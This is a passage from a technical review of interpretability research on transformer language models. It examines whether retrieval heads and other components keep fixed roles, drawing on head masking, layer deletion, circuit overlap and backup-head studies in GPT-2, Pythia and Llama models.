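| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.0620 | 0.0612 | at least 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.0613 | 0.0606 | at least 98% |

The last column and the ceilings are approximate calculations from the averages in Lin and colleagues' paper and its appendix, not results they report. The calculations assume that both averages cover the same steps. If we also treat every step as average, about 66% of Llama-3.1-8B's active heads come from the top 20, 84% from the top 50 and 96% from the top 100. The share rises as the overlap falls. The comparison is therefore good evidence for a fixed pool, although it was meant to rule one out.

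Lin and colleagues are right that a top-20 list misses roughly a third of the activity in this model. But the count of 238 heads exaggerates how widely that activity is spread. At most 100 heads account for at least 95% of it, whereas any 100 would account for only 42% if all 238 were equally active.

Whether heads that contribute only occasionally count as retrieval heads depends on the threshold. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses an average score of 0.01 as the threshold and finds 183 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B across five languages, 84 of which are shared by all five.

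Lin and colleagues also cite entropy, a measure of how evenly activity is spread. They report 3.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and compare it with 3.0, the value if 20 heads shared retrieval equally. The comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline assumes probabilities that add up to one. Their formula instead uses each head's probability of being active, and these add up to the average number of active heads. Under the formula as written, a fixed set of 20 heads, each active at half the steps, would score 6.9.

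Even with a fixed pool, the active heads can change from one token to the next. An overlap of 0.28 between neighbouring steps means that two sets of 13 share between five and six heads. Two random draws of 13 from a pool of 100 would share fewer than two on average, so there is some continuity, but more than half of the active heads seem to be replaced at each step. This would be a shift during generation if different heads were doing the same job at different steps.

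### How much of the turnover is real

Some of the turnover comes from the all-or-nothing score. A head that gives 31% of its attention to the right token in the needle and 30% to the token beside it counts as active. If those two figures swap at the next step, the head counts as inactive, although it is reading almost the same mixture of information. Attention sinks make this worse. A head that gives half its attention to the first token of the text and 40% to the right token in the needle scores zero, even though the needle supplies most of what the head writes.

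The number of active heads also varies a great deal, which lowers the overlap even when no head is replaced. If five heads are active at one step and the same five plus 15 others are active at the next, the overlap is only 0.25. This is not an extreme case for Llama-3.1-8B, since five and 20 are each about one standard deviation from its average.

More importantly, the model may do different things at different steps. It has to look up the digits of a random identifier, but it could supply the hyphens from its knowledge of the format and the words "magic word" from the question. If a token does not occur in the needle, every head scores zero by definition. Some heads may therefore drop out only because the model has briefly stopped retrieving.

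Even a small change of task can bring in different heads. When Patel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer in German from a needle in another language, only two of the top 15 heads were also in the top 15 for copying within German.

A better comparison would use moments when the model copies the same token from the same place, as in the 37 sheep example. Averages over all pairs of neighbouring steps do not isolate these moments.

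### Masking the heads active at each step

Lin and colleagues tested whether the model needs the active heads by masking them. For each token, they ran the model once to see which heads scored 1 and discarded its output token. They then masked those heads and ran the model again to generate the token for the answer. For comparison, they masked either the top static heads or random heads, using the average number of dynamic heads in both cases.

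Masking the dynamic heads hurt Llama-3.1-8B far more than masking either of the other groups. In a second experiment, with a haystack of 5,000 tokens and 20 runs per setting, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked dynamic heads rose to 20. Other heads, including several of the top 20 static ones, began to attend to the needle after the masking, but this did not restore the correct answer. Lin and colleagues therefore call the dynamic heads "irreplaceable".

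The experiment shows that these heads matter causally at the steps where they are active, but it gives little evidence about whether the set shifts. Lin and colleagues identified the token the model was about to output, then removed all the heads attending to it. Those heads would be important at that step whether or not they came from a fixed pool. The static heads make a weak comparison because some of them are attending to something else at that step, while some of the heads that are copying remain active. Masking the heads that had been active one step earlier would have been a better test. If that did nearly as much damage, the turnover would be largely an artefact of scoring.

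The two conditions also remove the same number of heads only on average. When 30 heads are active, the dynamic condition removes all 30, while the static condition still removes about 13.

The drop to zero looks more dramatic than it should because the model got credit only for reproducing the whole identifier. A hypothetical model that copied each token correctly 90% of the time would reproduce a 24-token identifier without a mistake only 8% of the time. Lin and colleagues also used a score that gives partial credit, which better measures how much retrieval failed.

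### Questions that require several facts

Copying an identifier is unusually simple, so Lin and colleagues repeated their analysis on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. Instead of the copying score, they measured the share of each head's attention that went to the relevant facts, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens, and counted heads above a threshold as active. Masking the active heads at each step again hurt performance more than masking static or random heads.

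This version is less circular because a head no longer has to attend to the token that comes next, but it is a weaker test of shift than the needle task. A model that combines two facts has to find one, then the other, and then phrase an answer, so different heads may be active because the model is doing a different job at each step. For this task, Lin and colleagues show variation in ten heads during one answer, and they chose the ten that varied most.

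They also tested whether the model's internal state predicts which heads will be active. They took the final-layer vector at one step and the retrieval scores of all heads at the same or a later step, then found the weighted combination of each that correlated best with the other. On the needle task, the correlation was 0.966 within a step, 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. A separate network trained to predict the active heads at the same step had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 across the five models (F1 combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of active heads that it found).

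Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of internal planning, but a simpler explanation would suffice. Copying an identifier takes many consecutive tokens, so a state that only encodes that the model is copying would also predict high scores for the next few steps. Predicting the score within the same step is even easier, because the final-layer vector determines the output token and the retrieval score depends on that token. Predictability is also not evidence that heads change roles, because the activity of a head that follows a fixed rule should be predictable from the model's state.

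Choosing heads afresh at each step brought some practical benefit, but it was uneven. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of the context a model had access to when it answered HotpotQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly correct answers to 45.6% of questions with heads that the trained network selected at each step, compared with 39.8% with five static heads. The advantage was less than two percentage points in three other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B static heads did better, by 42.8% to 38.4%. With ten heads instead of five, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.6% using dynamic heads and 28.0% using either static heads or heads drawn at random for each retrieval.

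### Fixed heads and changing targets

The decoding method in *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same 16 "query-focused" retrieval heads throughout generation. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) defines such heads by how much attention they pay to relevant context when given a question, without requiring literal copying. At each step, DySCO averages the attention of the 16 heads, picks out the tokens that receive the most, and raises the attention that every head in the model pays to them.

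One of their test tasks holds the function nearly constant. The model receives a long list of links between points and has to trace a route. Each point on the route has exactly one outgoing link, so the model repeats the same operation, finding the next link, with a different target each time. On lists of about 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 19% of the problems without DySCO and 33% with it. It solved 20% when DySCO used 16 random heads instead of the retrieval heads, and 23% when DySCO used the retrieval heads but chose a set of tokens at the start and never updated it.

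A small, fixed group of retrieval heads can keep finding what the model needs as it generates an answer. This result is more impressive because Ye and colleagues had identified the group on a different set of questions. But it doesn't show that all 16 heads work at every step. DySCO averages over the group, so a few heads could be doing the retrieval at any given step, and which ones do it could change considerably during generation.

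*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) comes closer to locating the changes in time. Go and Park wanted to save memory by discarding stored keys and values that the important heads would not need, which requires identifying those heads early. For each generated token, they measured how strongly each head attended to its highest-weighted position in the prompt, excluding sinks and the most recent tokens, and they ranked the heads by the total over the whole answer. They then compared this ranking with rankings based on a single token. The average rank correlation was 0.58 for the last token of the prompt and 0.77 for the first token of the answer, where 1 would mean an identical order.

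Programming problems were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.41 at the first generated token. About five formatting tokens, such as code fences and keywords, typically came before the first content token, where the correlation recovered to 0.77. Go and Park conclude that the set of active heads changes mainly between prompt and answer and at formatting tokens, and stays stable across content tokens.

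Their intervention gives this some practical support. In Llama-3.1-8B, once they had switched to using the prompt to choose which tokens to keep, using it to choose the heads as well lowered scores by another 10.6 percentage points on a test of long-context recall and 4.3 on the programming problems. Most of the stored keys and values were discarded in these tests, so the results measure how well each signal guides compression, not what the heads contribute in an intact model.

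This result fits poorly with the claim that the active heads change at nearly every token, but the two sets of measurements don't directly contradict each other. Lin and colleagues identify which heads copy a particular token, while Go and Park rank all heads by how sharply they focus on anything in the prompt. The ranking of a thousand heads can stay broadly the same while a dozen near the top change places. Sharp attention also doesn't identify a head's function, since a head could focus just as sharply on one passage to copy a name and on another to check a date. Go and Park do give a reason to separate kinds of token before averaging, since writing the keyword that opens a function in code is a different task from writing the function's name.

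### Long reasoning traces

If heads changed roles gradually, they would have more time to do so during a chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wu and colleagues tested whether retrieval heads matter for this kind of reasoning by masking a fixed set of them throughout. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 45.1% to 2.0% when they masked 100 retrieval heads, and to 21.3% when they masked 100 random heads. The model often missed quantities given in the question, such as the price of a pair of trousers. The same group of heads therefore remains important in this longer output, but because the masking lasted throughout, the experiment can't show which heads in the group mattered at which point.

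*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a more specific case of stability, an "iteration head" that researchers identified in 2024. In a counting task, this head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". Much like an induction head, it performs the same operation each time on a different token.

Other heads are associated with particular kinds of reasoning. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) splits reasoning traces into steps at the blank lines and classifies each step from the model's internal activity at the end of it. Classification accuracy exceeds 85% for some heads, including several in the middle layers. Such a head might be more active when the model is checking its work than when it is calculating, in which case its activity would rise and fall over a long trace. This would be a shift only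 if different heads did the checking early and late in the same trace.

Studies of attention over whole reasoning traces mostly track which parts of the trace the model attends to, and do not identify the heads involved. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports that, as a model writes its final answer to a quantitative problem, the centre of its attention moves gradually towards later parts of the reasoning. This shift would occur even if the same heads attended to the reasoning throughout, moving from beginning to end.

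*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and failed attempts at the same problems by measuring how strongly each step depends on earlier ones. In the early layers, failed attempts depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours, while correct ones kept a link to the question. In the later layers, the final summary of a failed attempt had lost most of its connection to the early reasoning. These differences are in how information flows through whole layers, which can change without any individual head changing its function.

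Feed-forward layers have no attention weights, so they have no equivalent of a retrieval score. To track a feed-forward layer through an answer, researchers would have to measure what its neurons contribute to each token and compare only tokens for which the layer should have the same function.

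## Which components a task uses and how far tasks share them

A retrieval score tracks one function through an answer, but it doesn't show what else the answer depends on. To find out which parts of a model a task needs, researchers either delete, swap or reorder whole layers and measure how well the model still performs, or trace the circuit behind each of several tasks and count the components the circuits share. The layer experiments mainly provide evidence about how widely a function is spread across the model, and the circuit comparisons about whether the same component serves several tasks. Neither method follows a model through a long answer, so neither can detect components changing roles during generation.

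### Deleting and moving whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by setting the output of its attention heads and feed-forward layer to zero. In a second test, they swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, without further training. The first layer was an exception in every model, because deleting or moving it spread the predictions over a great many tokens. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

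A model can still predict the right token after a layer is deleted, even if the remaining layers do nothing new to replace it. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the right token's score, and its nearest rival scores 3. Deleting one layer lowers the right token's score from 6 to 4, which still beats 3. This is redundancy, and a measure that records only the top token doesn't show the drop in score.

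The other explanation is gradual refinement. Suppose the ideal score is 8 and each layer closes half of the remaining gap, so that when the score so far is $s$, a layer adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8 - s)$$

Starting from 0, three such layers add 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. Without the first layer, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2, for a total of 6. The second layer now adds twice as much as before, but it applies the same rule. Swapping two of these layers makes no difference.

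Lad and colleagues also looked at what the moved layers wrote, which is closer to a test of reassignment. Let $f_\ell$ be the function that layer $\ell$ applies and $x_\ell$ the stream it normally receives. After a swap, layer $\ell+1$ runs first and receives $x_\ell$. For the layer that moves forward, two of their measures then amount to

$$\text{self-similarity} = \cos\big(f_{\ell+1}(x_\ell),\, f_{\ell+1}(x_{\ell+1})\big)$$

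$$\text{index similarity} = \cos\big(f_{\ell+1}(x_\ell),\, f_\ell(x_\ell)\big)$$

Self-similarity measures how close a moved layer's output is to its usual output, and index similarity measures how close it is to what the layer it replaced would have produced. In Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, components mostly kept producing outputs close to their usual ones. But in much of the first half of the network, a feed-forward layer that had moved forward produced output closer to that of the layer it had replaced.

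This result shows that neighbouring feed-forward layers respond alike to the same stream, as the layers in the halving example do. It doesn't establish that a layer adopts its neighbour's role, because index similarity compares two layers on the same input, while self-similarity compares one layer on two different inputs. In the second half of the network, feed-forward layers mostly kept writing their usual output wherever they were placed, and this output had little in common with their neighbours' output. These layers seem more specialised.

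Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made more drastic changes, mostly to the 32-layer model Llama-2-7B. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to the same canvas. As they skipped more of the middle layers, scores on a set of standard tests declined gradually, and versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters followed a similar pattern. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, much more than skipping them, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing. This suggests that the middle layers are not interchangeable. Repeating one layer had pushed the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive.

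Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them. Running them all on the same input and averaging their outputs also did less damage, although scores on the GSM8K arithmetic problems fell steeply. On one problem, the model with averaged layers set up the right sums but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. Performance improved when Sun and colleagues fed the averaged output back through the same layers several times, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers running in parallel.

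We would expect this if some layers, like the heads that are dormant on some texts, contribute only when they receive suitable input. The damage from copying the central layer is also evidence against a looser form of the repurposing idea, in which middle layers are general-purpose units that can substitute for one another.

### Four proposed stages of inference

From these and other results, Lad and colleagues propose that models process a token in four stages. In the first, "detokenization", early heads attend to nearby tokens and assemble the pieces of words and names. For instance, one head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B attends from the end of a long word such as "circumnavigate" back to its beginning. The second stage, "feature engineering", builds information about meaning. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences,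 and the classifiers did best on vectors from the middle layers. Next-token predictions made directly from those vectors were still very uncertain.

Around the midpoint, the predictions begin to narrow. Lad and colleagues call this stage "prediction ensembling" because it coincides with the emergence of many neurons that each promote a particular set of tokens. The density of these neurons peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last stage, "residual sharpening", neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. Running a block of five late layers twice made the final predictions more confident. Sun and colleagues' repetition was destructive because the copies replaced other layers, whereas here every layer still ran.

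Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons work as an ensemble by trying to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used a group of token-promoting neurons did better than those that used any one of them, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. That suggests the information is spread over many neurons, but a classifier can also use information that the model does not use.

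If the stages are real, they are a stable division of labour by depth. But they are averages over a million tokens, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that individual tokens may follow different paths and that one layer may take part in several stages. The averages would look the same whether a neuron always promoted its tokens or did so only sometimes.

### Factual recall

Researchers have often treated feed-forward layers as the place where a model stores facts, so facts are a good test of how these layers share work. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for that place. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored parts of the original computation and measured how far the right answer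 recovered. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, had a particularly strong effect.

If those layers held the fact, they should also be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this and found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer to edit. One possible reason is that an edit only has to change what reaches the output, which it can do before or after the point where the fact normally enters the stream. A successful edit therefore does not identify the component that supplies the fact in the unedited model.

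Recalling a fact also appears to be divided among components. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads promoted things associated with the Colosseum, while others promoted countries in general. Feed-forward layers also contributed. The model answered "Italy" because that was the answer all these contributions promoted, and no single component had to select it.

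In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a similar division when the 24-layer GPT2-Medium completed sentences such as "The capital of France is". Nine feed-forward layers built up the representation at the country's position. Seven attention heads then attended to that position from the end of the sentence and promoted the capital.

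Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, claims that factual recall can be far more concentrated. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until a model had lost 80% of its accuracy on short factual prompts. This took between 4 and 135 ablations in the Pythia models, depending on the model and the set of facts, but only one in every Qwen2.5 model. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, whereas each head in Pythia has its own.

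The comparison exaggerates the difference, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven heads at once. A bigger problem is that the critical heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models were in the very first layer, and Lad and colleagues found that every model they tested needed its first layer to make any sensible prediction. The same groups of first-layer heads also had the largest effect on the test with Mary, John and the apple, so they may simply be necessary for processing text in general. Venkatesh's controls can't rule this out, because they removed heads or layers elsewhere in the network. The two families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

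Venkatesh also reports that the important heads in Pythia depend on which facts the model recalls. For Pythia-6.9B, the most important head was in layer 4 when the test used all 357 facts the model knew, and in layer 16 when it used the 84 facts every Pythia model knew. The number of ablations needed rose from 4 to 93. If this result holds up, it would suggest that easy facts have more routes to the output than difficult ones.

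But the results are hard to reconcile. The 84 facts should be among the 357, since Pythia-6.9B knew all 84. Removing layer 16 reportedly reduced accuracy on the larger set to zero, but removing any single layer reduced accuracy on the smaller set by no more than 30%. If the model fails on all 357 facts without layer 16, it should also fail on all 84, unless something else about the test changed.

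### How many heads two circuits share

Counting components directly is a better way to tell whether two tasks share them. Merullo and colleagues did this for two tasks that have little in common on the surface. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. In Colored Objects, the prompt describes three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

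To trace each circuit, they used path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, let the change reach only selected later components, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They began with the heads that affected the output directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back through the network. Both circuits detect a repeated word, use it to direct attention, and copy a word to the output with "mover heads". Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of heads the size of these circuits would share about two of GPT2-Medium's 384 heads.

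For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced the task of completing capitals and a "greater-than" task, in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They report overlaps of 17% to 25% with the first two tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with the 78%, because they are shares of one circuit instead of both combined, and because they include feed-forward layers, which the researchers did not trace for the first two tasks. Their lists of heads allow a like-for-like comparison:

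| Pair of tasks in GPT2-Medium | Heads in both circuits | Share of the heads in either circuit | Share of the heads in the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Colored Objects | 25 | 78% | 89% |
| Colored Objects and greater-than | 4 | 12% | 44% |
| IOI and greater-than | 3 | 9% | 33% |
| Capitals and either IOI or Colored Objects | 4 | 13% | 57% |

All the percentages except the 78% are calculated from those lists. The first pair stands out by either measure, but the overlap between the capitals circuit and IOI is 13% or 57%, depending on the denominator. Merullo and colleagues also point out that there is no settled rule for which heads are important enough to include in a circuit.

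High overlap between tasks can reflect a shared answer format instead of shared reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem about its own results, in which heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might have helped to weigh the evidence or only to produce "yes" or "no". Similarly, IOI and Colored Objects both end with copying a word from the prompt, which explains the overlap in their mover heads but not in the heads that detect repetition.

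Counting shared heads also doesn't show what those heads do. Two tasks might use the same head for the same operation or for different operations. Both cases count as overlap, but only the second is clear evidence that the head has more than one use. Two tasks might also use different heads to perform the same operation, which doesn't count as overlap.

### The same heads performing the same operation

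Merullo and colleagues also tried to repair the Colored Objects circuit with a mechanism from the IOI circuit. GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, though its answer was always one of the three colours in the question. In IOI, three "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, and a "negative mover head" lowers the score of whatever it attends to. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the negative mover head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt.

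The researchers forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Altering only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and altering only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because the intervention gave the model information about which answers were wrong. The effects further along the circuit are more informative. As the IOI circuit predicts, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours after the intervention, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads therefore still performed the same operation on the new task, even though it normally does nothing useful there. Measuring only their importance would have wrongly suggested that they had lost their role.

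The heads shared with the greater-than task also seem to perform their usual function. Three of them are induction heads that attend from the second "17" to the "32" that followed the first "17". Such heads help find a name, a colour or a year, depending on the task, but they use the same operation each time.

It is less clear whether the capitals task uses the same copying operation. Four mover heads that copy names or colours in the other tasks attend to "France" and promote "Paris". They may be copying information about Paris that earlier feed-forward layers have already added at that position, or they may be converting the country into its capital themselves. Path patching showed that what the heads read from that position depends heavily on early feed-forward layers, which favours the first interpretation but does not prove it.

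Changing the prompt format is a stricter test because the task stays the same. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) extended the IOI prompts for GPT-2 small so that they repeated the right name as well as the wrong one. In one prompt, Mary and John go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone whose name the model must supply. A circuit that rejects any repeated name should fail on these prompts, but the model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time.

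The circuit that Nainani and colleagues traced for these prompts contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 new connections that carried information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. A version with a third "Mary" added another 10 connections. The overlap in connections was therefore 92% and 85%, and the overlap in components was 100%.

The components also kept performing the same operations, which is why the circuit succeeded less often. The inhibition heads now received a signal about both names, and the signal about the right name reduced the model's preference for it. One earlier head attended mainly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the circuit did better when that was the right name. But the new circuits reproduced only a little over three-quarters of the model's preference for the right name, so the 100%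 figure doesn't rule out contributions from other heads.

The same study shows how an experiment can create an apparent change in what a component does. Nainani and colleagues found that the original circuit, run by itself on the new prompts, did better than the whole model. With three mentions of "Mary", its logit difference was 3.17, compared with 1.23 for the model. To isolate a circuit, researchers mean-ablate every connection outside it. The original circuit had no connection for a repetition of the right name, so the ablation hid that repetition and left only the wrong name to suppress. One inhibition head strongly favoured the wrong name in the isolated circuit but attended about equally to both repeated names in the whole model, so studying only the isolated circuit would give a wrong account of what the head does in the model.

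### The same heads responding to different signals

Circuits can use all the same components and still differ in how those components communicate. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt instead of averaging over many. For every head in a circuit, they looked for the "signals" behind its attention. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of the directions the head uses to match queries with keys. They removed signals in order of importance until the head's attention to the chosen token fell below a threshold, then took the removed signals as the explanation for that attention.

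The circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depended mainly on the order of the two names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes of wording. The heads received different signals in different groups, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language. The circuits were more similar for more closely related languages.

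Whether this is multiple use depends on how one describes the operation. A head that attends to the name marked by earlier components performs one operation, whatever form the mark takes. If the mark means "not repeated" in one prompt and "mentioned first" in another, one could also say that the head applies two criteria. The method identifies what directs a head's attention, but it doesn't show that the head then does something different with the name. A claim of different operations would need evidence of that too.

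A head's behaviour can also change within a single prompt. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 models long sequences made of a few random tokens in several fixed orders. The token after *c* might be *a* in one order and *b* in another. Some induction heads in early layers attended to both, as an ordinary induction head would, but others in later layers came to attend, over the course of the sequence, to the token that had followed in the matching order.

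The same difference appeared in ordinary language. After a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco that went on to mention the Alamo, one late head attended more from "San" to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended about equally to both.

The late heads seem to change their behaviour because their input improves. Saanum and colleagues ablated a head in layer 13 that attends one position back. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the context, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right order. This is consistent with the induction head following a fixed rule and becoming more selective as earlier heads supply more information about the context.

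The head in GPT-2 small that both copies digits and predicts base64 is therefore a better example of one head with two operations than any in these circuit studies. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, because researchers looking for reuse tend to pick tasks that plausibly need the same operation.

### Different heads performing the same operation

Low overlap can also be misleading, because two tasks that share few heads may still use related mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on larger models, listing the ten heads with the strongest direct influence on each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL.

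Merullo and colleagues then examined what GPT2-XL's ten IOI heads did on Colored Objects. On both tasks, four of the heads copied the tokens they attended to, and a fifth suppressed the tokens it attended to. These five heads worked the same way on Colored Objects even though they were no longer in its top ten. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more routes to the output, so two similar tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. A falling overlap score may therefore reflect more heads of the same kind rather than heads that are more specialised for particular tasks.

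Researchers can also start with the heads and see which tasks they support. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues found that they could make a model perform a particular task by masking some of its heads, with no instruction in the prompt and no change to the weights. They call the group of heads that a task needs a "functional pathway", and report that suppressing heads outside the pathway can improve performance.

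This is good evidence that selecting from a fixed set of heads can be enough to change what a model does. But the researchers switched the heads on and off themselves in these experiments, so the results don't show that an ordinary instruction works that way. The existence of separate pathways also doesn't show that a head belonging to two of them performs different operations in each.

A single task can also have more than one route through a model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word that may consist of several tokens. To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues took a head's output from a prompt that repeated a word such as "waxwing" and inserted it into a prompt without the repetition. They measured whether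 this raised the probability of the word's second token, "ax", one step before the model would need it. A head that copied only the next token should not have this effect.

In the four models tested, the heads that scored highest for copying concepts were mostly different from those that scored highest for copying tokens, and the two scores were uncorrelated across heads. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left word-for-word copying intact. With the token heads ablated, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

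A few heads did some token copying and some word copying. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B had the third-highest score for copying tokens, but it also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may perform a single operation, copying the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. They did not test these heads separately, so this is still a hypothesis.

Ablating 32 token heads made Llama-2-7B paraphrase a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same effect. Both models could still reproduce the meaning but no longer the exact wording.

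The model could still copy lists of ordinary English words after ablation of either the token heads or the concept heads. According to Feucht and colleagues, both groups contribute to copying meaningful text in the intact model. Ablating only the token heads might therefore have made the concept heads seem to take over copying that they were already helping to do.

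## Removing a component and finding that others compensate

Researchers test whether one component takes over from another by comparing what the remaining components contribute before and after a removal. They have done this most thoroughly in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John. Removing the heads that supply the right name reduces performance on this task surprisingly little. Later studies found similar compensation in other models and on ordinary text, but also that a model can compensate without any component taking on a new role.

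### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

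The circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it, and record that the name is repeated. At the end of the sentence, the inhibition heads pass this signal to three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The name movers therefore attend more to "Mary" than to "John", and write "Mary" into the residual stream.

To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reached the same classification of all five heads from their weights alone. It also found that each head implements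 many relations besides name copying, which is some evidence of multiple use.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, so the heads' output no longer carried any information about which name was right. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

When they measured every head's effect again, heads that had made small positive contributions had become the main contributors, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the correct name's score less than before. They called eight of the newly important heads "backup name movers".

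Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two attended mainly to "John".

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have taken over anything. They run in parallel with the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so their input and output are the same whether or not the name movers are working. If their measured effects changed, the cause must lie in later feed-forward layers or the final normalisation. The other six are in layers 10 and 11 and could respond to the removal. Wang and colleagues selected heads whose effect after the removal exceeded 2%. They call this threshold arbitrary, and a head can pass it without having changed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once the main heads are gone.

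Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. The results stayed similar when they removed random sets of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left the two differing by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original preference. Even with the backup heads included, the circuit doesn't fully predict how the model will respond when heads are removed.

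### Copy suppression

Part of the compensation comes from the two heads that oppose the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. Given the text "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small's earlier layers predict "love", which has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The head does this for a wide range of tokens that earlier layers predict and that are already in the context.

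To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities. This result is not very specific to the head, because the parts of the same procedure also preserved over half the effect of many other late heads. The head's weights provide more direct evidence. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most.

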